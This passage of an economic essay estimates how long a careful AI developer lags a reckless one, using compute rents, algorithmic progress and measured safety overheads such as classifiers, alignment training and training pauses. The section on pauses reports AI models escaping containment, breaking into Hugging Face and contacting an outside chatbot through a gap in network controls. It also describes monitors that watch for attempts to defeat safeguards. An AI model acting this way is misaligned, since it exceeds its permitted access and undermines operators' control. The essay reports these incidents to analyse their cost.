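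Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives reason to expect a shortage of this kind. In it, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that if all the world's AI chips had run an open-weight model similar to Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text each request contained. Supply is growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand appears to be growing about tenfold, though the comparison is rough because the analysis relies on imperfect proxies for demand. The analysis concerns running models, but the same chips can train them, so companies with paying customers compete for chips with developers who want to train models.

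Newer chips came under the same pressure later in the year. Parekh reports that rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's prices per token fell 49%. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to what developers pay for the chips to train a model.

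Price levels from different indexes are hard to compare, so it is safer to follow one index over time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour on October 16, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 in late November for the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

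By late November, rents seemed to be easing. Ornn's index of actual deals, quoted by Parekh, showed rents down 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and down 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. SpaceX, which rents out many Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for about $5. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that some developers may have committed to more servers than they could use.

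New American rules may have contributed to the easing in rental prices by stopping Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which frees those chips for other customers. But the easing was uneven. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that the B200's implied price went back up to $9.52 in the week to November 28, while the B300's fell to $10.85.

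Forecasts also differ. SemiAnalysis wrote in the spring that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. Its analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) later counted, in *Datacenters 2027*, more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, and warned that the shortage could move from buildings to chips. In November the firm told clients that it saw signs of a broader cooldown. It helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it knows the market well but also has a stake in it. A few weeks of lower prices can't show whether the new data centres or a chip shortage will affect rents more.

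### Why rents matter most to small developers

A small developer may need chips for only one training run, and buying them means paying for years of use. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at about $26,000, without the server around it. At $2.35 an hour, renting one for three months costs about $5,100. For a run on 1,000 chips, the developer would pay $5.1 million in rent, or $26 million for the chips alone before it had bought any servers or found a building with enough electricity. (Short rentals often cost more per hour than the one-year contract used here, but the difference would have to be fivefold to make buying cheaper.)

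Large AI companies are much better protected from rising rents. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts for clusters that draw 50 to 100 megawatts or more, enough to power roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A company that signed such a contract before the shortage keeps paying the old price. It can also renew its leases on older chips, so those chips don't become available to other customers.

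Small customers have to take whatever compute is left. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out, and some of the larger cloud companies no longer rented out single servers. A customer with enough money for the rent may therefore still be unable to get any compute.

Those who did find chips could pay much more for them. SpaceX's new price for small clusters, $10 to $12, is about what its big customers already paid, so before the cut small customers were paying 25% to 55% extra. This premium acts as a second overhead for a small careful developer competing with a large reckless one. With k at 1.5, the small developer's safe build would have cost 1.9 to 2.3 times what the large company paid for the unsafe build. But small reckless developers pay the premium too, so a shortage lengthens a careful leader's head start over reckless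 rivals with less money.

### If costs stop falling

Each gap described so far closes only if costs eventually fall by a factor of k, which may not happen. Chips could approach physical limits, or the cost of memory, electricity and buildings could stop falling. If algorithms kept improving, the cost of a given capability would still fall, but more slowly. If every source of savings ran out, the unsafe build would settle at some lowest cost, f, and the safe build at k times f.

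Any developer with a budget between f and k·f could then afford the unsafe build but never the safe one, however long it waited. If f is $5 million and k is 1.5, this applies to budgets from $5 million to $7.5 million.

The floor also affects developers with somewhat more money, because costs would probably slow down as they approached it. Suppose that only the part of the cost above f shrinks:

c(t) = f + (c₀ − f) · exp(−gt).

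The reckless developer builds when c(t) falls to B, and the careful one when it falls to B/k. Solving for both dates and subtracting gives

T = ln[(B − f) / (B/k − f)] / g,

for any budget B larger than k·f. The next table keeps f at $5 million and k at 1.5, and assumes that the part above the floor halves every year. As with the other worked examples, these are calculations from assumed values.

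| Budget | Safety gap |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 8 months |
| $20 million | 10 months |
| $10 million | 19 months |
| $8 million | 38 months |
| More than $5 million, up to $7.5 million | never closes |
| $5 million or less | can afford neither build |

Without a floor, every developer who could afford neither build at the start would have a gap of seven months.

The last row shows the one protective effect of a floor, which is that the poorest developers can never afford even the unsafe build.

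A developer whose budget is between f and k·f can still get out of that range if its budget grows. If costs stay flat and the budget grows at a continuous rate r, the wait is ln(k)/r. For a k of 1.5 and a budget that grows by 10% a year, that is a little over four years. Any reduction in k through research would also let some developers out, because the top of the range is k·f.

Nobody has shown that AI hardware is close to a permanent price floor, and the 49% trend up to 2025 is evidence against one. But a long pause in price declines has the same effect as a floor while it lasts. Between the second quarter of 2024 and March 2026, the one-year rental price of an H100 fell and then returned to where it started. A careful developer that relied on H100s and missed the low prices would have been no closer to affording the safe build after almost two years of waiting, except through better algorithms.

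## How fast a given capability gets cheaper to train and run

Even when chip rental prices are flat, better algorithms and training data make the safe build affordable sooner. The algorithmic rate, a, can't be looked up the way chip prices can, and recent estimates range from about 1.6-fold to almost 60-fold a year.

Many of the most striking figures about cheap AI measure the cost of *running* a finished model, not of training one. The safety gap for a new model depends on the training cost, which the developer has to pay before anyone can use the model. Running costs matter for precautions that add to the cost of every answer, such as a second model that checks the first one's work. Training and running costs fall at different rates, and developers sometimes lower one by raising the other.

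### How researchers measure cheaper training

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on size, training data and date. By their estimate, a developer could match an earlier model with half the compute after 8.4 months, though the data fit any halving time between about 4.5 and 14.3 months at 95% confidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to a continuous annual rate of a = 0.99, or a 2.7-fold fall each year, which other writers usually round to threefold. The data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

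Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since reviewed its weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The statistical model falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Updated data have also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

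A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so each line is fitted to only a few models and can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through the two implies that training gets 244 million times more efficient every year.

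### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also co-wrote, puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Its main method gives a sixfold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, and two other methods give tenfold and twentyfold.

The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes of the lines. The estimate ranges from 16-fold to 60-fold per year, depending on how the slopes are weighted.

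A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that most of this result comes from a few models, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match these models with less compute. The objection matters for the safety gap because the formula compares two developers with the same methods, and a developer whose methods were already efficient would not have seen its costs fall so fast.

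Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year. This covers all stages of training, including the later ones in which developers teach a model to reason, for which there is very little public data. Ho treats this as a rough guess, with an 80% probability that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

All of these estimates come from models that companies happened to release. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

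Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. The combined gain averages 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is lower than threefold a year. Some innovations help only at larger scales, the public text collections contain little synthetic data, and easy benchmarks may not reward the same improvements as hard ones.

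| Source | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | – |

(The ranges aren't directly comparable. Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation, and Ho's best guess comes with a subjective 80% interval.)

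Threefold remains a reasonable middle value for the worked examples. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two estimates made in other ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of the prices of open models found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The three estimates don't measure quite the same thing, so their agreement supports the threefold figure less than it seems to.

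### Whether small developers get the gains

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain part of the difference. The rest may come from innovations that save more compute the larger the model is, in which case small developers benefit less.

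Part of the gain from data comes from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the original model, BERT, and needed only 3% of the compute, but someone had to train BERT first. Estimates that count only the smaller model's compute therefore show a saving that a developer can't get without access to a stronger model.

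The main evidence on the effect of scale is an experiment by the MIT group behind the meek-models argument. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before the transformer arrived in 2017.

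Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, which brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of almost 300 unexplained. So they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared how quickly each improved. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

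Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the assumed typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an estimate that early transformers are 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The total efficiency gain is 3,360-fold, and 88% of it (measured in logarithms) depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

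The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the difference. But other evidence supports the result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) sorted well-known innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute to help, then tested them on a small model. Those expected to work at any scale improved the model, while those expected to need scale, which include the most important innovations in the field, did nothing or made it slightly worse.

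If this is right, a high measured rate of algorithmic progress doesn't guarantee that a *fixed* capability is getting cheaper. Suppose a company trains ever larger models using a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token, and never improves the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the company's efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year only because its models are getting larger, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold. Once the company switches to the new design, the compute it needs for any particular capability stops falling. A careful developer waiting to afford the safe build would then have to rely on cheaper hardware or better data.

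Savings for a fixed capability would also arrive in steps. If a new method cuts the cost of a capability to a quarter, it immediately closes every open gap with a k of 4 or less, provided the careful developer can use it. If the next such method is years away, a gap that opens in the meantime may last about as long as it would if only hardware improved.

The effect varies among small developers, though. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the round number used earlier, Patel and Han's largest training runs would cost $100. A developer with $1 million could afford 10²³ FLOP, more than the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. That developer has much less money than OpenAI but enough to benefit from most of the innovations that depend on scale.

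The few direct comparisons fit this pattern. At up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, training became 1.57 times as efficient each year. If hardware improved at the usual 49% a year, algorithms and data contributed about a 1.7-fold gain a year to the seven-year fall in the cost of training GPT-2, described earlier. Ho cites a comparison between GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used the same compute and scored far better on MMLU. This implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. These comparisons cover different years and tests, so they are only suggestive, but threefold a year looks plausible for a developer with a million dollars and too fast for one with a thousand.

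A developer's skill may matter more than any of these averages. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports efficiency differences of up to 61-fold between developers, compared with a 7.5-fold gain shared by all of them over the period studied. Efficiency also varied a good deal between models from the same developer. A careful developer whose methods are twice as efficient as its reckless rival's can offset a k of 2 and build on the same day. One with poor methods may wait far longer than its safety overhead would suggest.

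### The price of running a model

Running costs are easier to observe because companies publish their prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023, that cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* with an example. In January 2025 OpenAI released a version of its reasoning model o3 that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far from the average rate the example is meant to illustrate.

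The rate was lowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and highest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. It also varied over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

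Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A rough calculation supports this. If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, running costs should fall about 4.5-fold a year, close to the rate after two years. The faster early decline would then come largely from shrinking profit margins and other changes that don't make a model cheaper to build.

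One of those changes can make building more expensive. Developers often train a small model for much longer than would minimize the training bill, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Patel and Han write that frontier models may use up to 100 times as much training data as the usual formula gives for their size. A company that does this can spend much more on training and still charge much less per answer, so a fall in running prices can't simply stand in for g in the formula for a new build.

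Training and running costs aren't completely separate. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers during training, so making a model cheaper to run also lowers that part of the training cost. But a developer pays its own computing costs for those answers rather than the market price, so a price drop that comes only from a competitor's lower profit margin doesn't make its training cheaper.

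### Why a broader price index falls more slowly

Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford finds a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, which Zhu estimated from thousands of benchmark results. The method is the one economists use to separate a fall in computer prices from an improvement in computers. It fits the equation

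log p = α + βθ + δₜ,

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, and β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model. The term δₜ changes from month to month and traces what happens to the price of a model whose capability stays the same.

From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell at a continuous rate of 0.51 a year, or about 40% annually, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.73, but that figure included a final month whose prices came from a different source.) The decline came from new models that were better than the old ones but cost about as much. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Two months in 2025 accounted for half of the decline, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

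Zhu's result depends on which benchmarks are used. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale show signs that their questions may have been in some models' training data. Dropping those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated distances between models and lowers the rate to between 0.34 and 0.38. Benchmarks in Roodman's study may have the same problem, which would make real abilities look cheaper than they are.

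Converted to the same units, Roodman's 13-fold fall is a rate of 2.56 a year, five times Zhu's. Much of the difference probably comes from what each measured. Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few well-informed customers would choose. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a certain capability, the price per token fell at 0.46 a year for a middling threshold and 0.84 for a higher one. Both rates are still much slower than 2.56, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap.

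Another reason is that Zhu's index tracks the price per token, while Roodman tracked the price per answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a newer model may need far fewer. If the price per token halves and the model also needs only a fifth as many tokens, each answer costs a tenth as much. A model with a lower listed price can also cost more to use. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that this happened in 32% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but completing the same tasks with it cost 38% more.

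Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. Token counts for each model came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the sample included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Roodman's data. So Zhu's paper doesn't contradict the 13-fold decline. Zhu's study also starts two years later than Roodman's. Someone who wants a particular test score for the lowest possible price should expect a rate closer to Roodman's, whereas Zhu's better describes the list prices an ordinary customer sees.

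### The gap at measured rates

The next table puts these rates into T = ln(k)/g. Hardware improves at 0.40 a year except in the row for rising rents, which assumes rents rise 35% a year while algorithms improve threefold. The gaps are calculated from these measured or assumed rates and are not published results.

| What is getting cheaper | g | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
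| **Training** | | | | | |
| Hardware alone | 0.40 | 2.9 months | 12 months | 21 months | 69 months |
| Threefold algorithmic gain, rents rising 35% | 0.80 | 1.4 months | 6.1 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| Hardware and a 1.57-fold algorithmic gain | 0.85 | 1.3 months | 5.7 months | 9.8 months | 33 months |
| Hardware and a threefold algorithmic gain | 1.50 | 0.8 months | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 18 months |
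| Hardware and a tenfold algorithmic gain | 2.70 | 0.4 months | 1.8 months | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| **Running (a different quantity)** | | | | | |
| Zhu's price index, per token | 0.51 | 2.2 months | 9.5 months | 16 months | 54 months |
| Roodman's lowest cost for a fixed score | 2.56 | 0.4 months | 1.9 months | 3.2 months | 11 months |

Better algorithms greatly shorten the gap for a developer that trains its own model. With k at 2, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the gap from 21 months to five and a half. That gain also keeps the gap finite when hardware rents rise, though the careful developer then waits almost twice as long as it would with the usual fall in hardware prices.

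The rate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain to give a precise gap. If k is 2, the gap is 7.6 months at the low end of Ho's range, a twofold gain, and 1.9 months at the high end, a 50-fold gain. With the gain held at threefold, k would have to fall from about 2.6 to 1.3 to shorten the gap by the same amount. Predicting how long a careful developer will be behind therefore requires a better estimate of algorithmic progress as much as of the safety overhead.

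A careful leader with ten times its rival's budget and a k of 2 is 23 months ahead if algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year, but only 7 months ahead if they improve tenfold. If small developers benefit less from new algorithms, a leader whose rival is very small may have a longer lead than one calculated from the threefold figure.

The rows for running costs apply to someone who uses a finished model on a fixed budget. Suppose a careful company doubles its costs by having a second model check every answer, while a reckless competitor skips the check. At Roodman's average rate, the careful company can afford the same service about three months later than its competitor. The wait is only two months soon after an ability first appears, when prices fall 75-fold a year, but it is more than five months two years later. Companies that adopt an ability late therefore wait longer to afford the same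 precaution.

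## How large the safety overhead is

The worked examples so far have used round numbers for the safety overhead, mostly 1.5 and 2. Most overheads that companies and researchers have measured are smaller, between 1% and 25%. But each measurement covers only one kind of precaution, and some of the most important sources of overhead aren't included in any of them.

### From a share of spending to k

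Companies report what they spend on safety in two ways, which convert to k differently. If a precaution adds 20% to the cost of the unsafe build, k is simply 1.2. But if a developer spends a total of M and a share s of that goes to safety, only (1 − s)M is left to pay for what a reckless developer would also have bought. Then

k = M / [(1 − s)M] = 1/(1 − s).

A 20% share therefore means a k of 1.25, and a 50% share means a k of 2. The formula assumes that the safety share does nothing for the system's abilities. If part of it also makes a better product, a reckless developer would pay for that part too, and k is smaller. (The conversions into k and into days below are arithmetic from reported figures and stated assumptions, not published results.)

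The best-known share is one that OpenAI promised. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to safety work, and set up a team called Superalignment to prevent future AI systems from disempowering or killing humanity. With g at 1.5, the middle rate from the training estimates, a 20% share gives

T = ln(1.25)/1.5 = 0.149 years,

or 54 days.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after the team's two leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's compute never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That share gives a k of 1.01 to 1.02 and a gap of two to five days. OpenAI has since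 said that it promised the compute to AI safety in general, not to this team. If so, other safety work also counts towards the 20%, and the team's share alone doesn't show how much of the pledge OpenAI fulfilled.

The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources, quoted by Quartz, said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. At 5% a year, the gap is 12 days instead of 54. The share would also shrink if OpenAI kept growing, because the 20% applied to computing power it had already secured. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the same chips would make up about 2% of the total after two years.

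Figures for staff are even scarcer. After Anthropic's models escaped from test environments in 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. If we assume for illustration that each engineer costs $1 million a year, the move would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic may lose more from not having the products those engineers would otherwise have built, but nobody has estimated that loss.

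### Training a model to behave

The clearest figure for the compute that goes into safety training dates from 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. That year OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written, then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce the kind of answers people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the compute for these two steps as 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for training GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) The two steps added 1.8% to the compute, which makes k about 1.02 and the gap about four days.

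This leaves out the experiments before the final runs and the people who wrote and ranked the answers, though the paper says all of these together cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did. It also leaves out the nine months Leike says OpenAI needed to do the work.

A reckless developer might not even save the 1.8%. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for what their customers wanted, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training a larger model. A company that cared only about sales would have paid for the same training, so a careful company would have had no extra cost. The same is probably true of much of what companies now call alignment training, since customers want models that follow instructions.

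OpenAI wrote more recently, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, but it gave no share of compute for this. It did estimate the overhead of monitoring models during training. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. These examine what the model did, and any reasoning it wrote down, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

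OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. Inference is the process of running a model to produce outputs. Training also uses compute to adjust the model's parameters, so the overhead on a whole build is smaller. If monitored inference makes up half of the build's compute, monitoring adds 10% and the gap is 23 days. If it made up all the compute, monitoring would add 20% and the gap would be 44 days.

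### Performance lost to safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, and recovering the lost performance takes extra compute. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested, described at the start, didn't hurt large models on programming problems and only slightly lowered their performance on Lambada. Training the models to behave as if the prompt were always there also made them slightly worse on Lambada.

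Safety training seems to hurt reasoning models more. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training a model to reason made it more accurate but also more likely to give harmful answers. Further safety training partly reversed both changes, reducing harmful answers but also lowering accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The paper compared two sets of safety examples, and the one that improved safety more also hurt reasoning more.

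They suspected that a model loses less when the safety examples resemble what it would have written itself. One of the sets, SafeChain, came from a model in the DeepSeek family, so a DeepSeek model might be expected to lose little by training on it. But SafeChain also reduced that model's harmful answers by less than it did for other models, and a low tax can simply mean that the training taught the model less safety.

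Researchers have since tried many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest of the model for safety, and training on safety examples with shorter reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models worked especially well in one comparison of methods for ordinary language models. It concludes that such methods shrink the tax but a slight loss remains. Its definition of the safety tax goes further and treats some loss of performance as inevitable. The programming results from Askell and colleagues are a counterexample, at least for a very light precaution.

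*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes another training method, defines the tax more carefully. The tax is J₀ − J, where J₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J is its performance afterwards, or zero if performance didn't fall. By this definition a method can be free of tax and still raise k, because the definition doesn't count the compute used for safety training. The *SAVeR²* method adds a warm-up stage, a search for training examples of moderate difficulty and a round of reinforcement learning, and a careful developer has to supply the compute for all three.

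Converting lost accuracy into k requires knowing how much compute would restore it. The amount could be large, since performance improves slowly with compute. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues used for their meek-models argument, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.155. If safety training raised the reducible loss by 1%, the developer would need 1.01^(1/0.155), or 1.066, times the compute to make up for it. For a 5% rise, k would be 1.37 and the gap two and a half months. For a 10% rise, k would be 1.85 and the gap almost five months. These values are only illustrative, because scores on reasoning benchmarks may follow a different curve. Still, making up for a loss of performance that looks minor on a benchmark could easily take more compute than all the alignment training that went into InstructGPT.

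### Checking what a model writes

For precautions that add to the cost of every answer, the gaps here use Roodman's average rate for running costs, 2.56 a year.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues added smaller models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block anything that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. These filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, even though they were built from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to save compute. That gives a k of 1.24 and a gap of 30 days. With the filters, the refusal rate in ordinary conversations also rose by 0.38 percentage points.

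In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first strengthened the protection with a new filter that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This used about 50% more compute than the old filters. If the old filters' 23.7% overhead is the right starting point, k rose to about 1.36.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute in two steps. They first had a small filter check everything and pass only the suspicious tenth or so to a larger one. The small filter uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so the pair uses 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of what the large filter would use alone. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. They then replaced the small filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes. The final system uses less than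 a fortieth as much compute as the compute-heavy version, which brings the overhead below 1%. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

On these figures, the gap shrank from 43 days to about one. For cheaper compute alone to shrink it that much, running costs would have to fall at more than 30 times the rate Roodman measured.

The figure leaves out the cost of developing the filters. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that comes to $340,000, which is a tiny expense for Anthropic but about a third of a $1 million budget. The filters are also designed only to stop users from misusing the model, not to stop a model that pursues aims of its own.

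OpenAI's overhead has sometimes been higher. When it introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI also uses small, fast filters to pick out relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, which a larger model then judges. A 16% share gives a k of 1.19 and a gap of 25 days, but 16% is the top of a range, not an average.

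Some safety measures reduce a careful company's income instead of adding to its expenses. Dario Amodei has listed measures from the past year that he calls very costly to Anthropic commercially, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of these measures. Neither estimates the amount. If such measures cost a company 10% of its budget, the effect would be the same as a k of 1.11, and a new build would arrive 26 days later at g = 1.5.

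### Pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. Their length counts towards D, the calendar time added to the gap.

The first came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and tested its research environments. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra, its most capable model, could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

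The second pause began with a smaller incident. On September 20 a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days. OpenAI announced the wider pause only on September 25, so some of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

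The pauses lasted 25 days in total. At g = 1.5, an 11% overhead causes the same delay. The 11% figure may be too high, because OpenAI kept training smaller models in August and its customers could use ChatGPT throughout the September pause. It may also be too low, because OpenAI won't resume training the model that escaped and plans a new run with more alignment work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the abandoned run had already taken a month, repeating it would more than double the delay.

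It is also debatable whether the pauses count as safety overhead, since OpenAI might have avoided them by securing its systems earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument in August, saying its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic had its own escapes, and according to the Chinese report on its 150 engineers, it also suspended non-essential training. Skipping precautions can therefore cause delays too, which makes the effective gap between careful and reckless developers smaller than T.

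The next table puts the measured overheads side by side.

| Precaution | k | Gap | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building (g = 1.5)** | | | |
| InstructGPT's alignment training | 1.02 | 4 days | Staff, data, months of work |
| OpenAI's monitoring during training | up to about 1.2 | up to about 44 days | Security engineering |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | 1.25 | 54 days | Staff |
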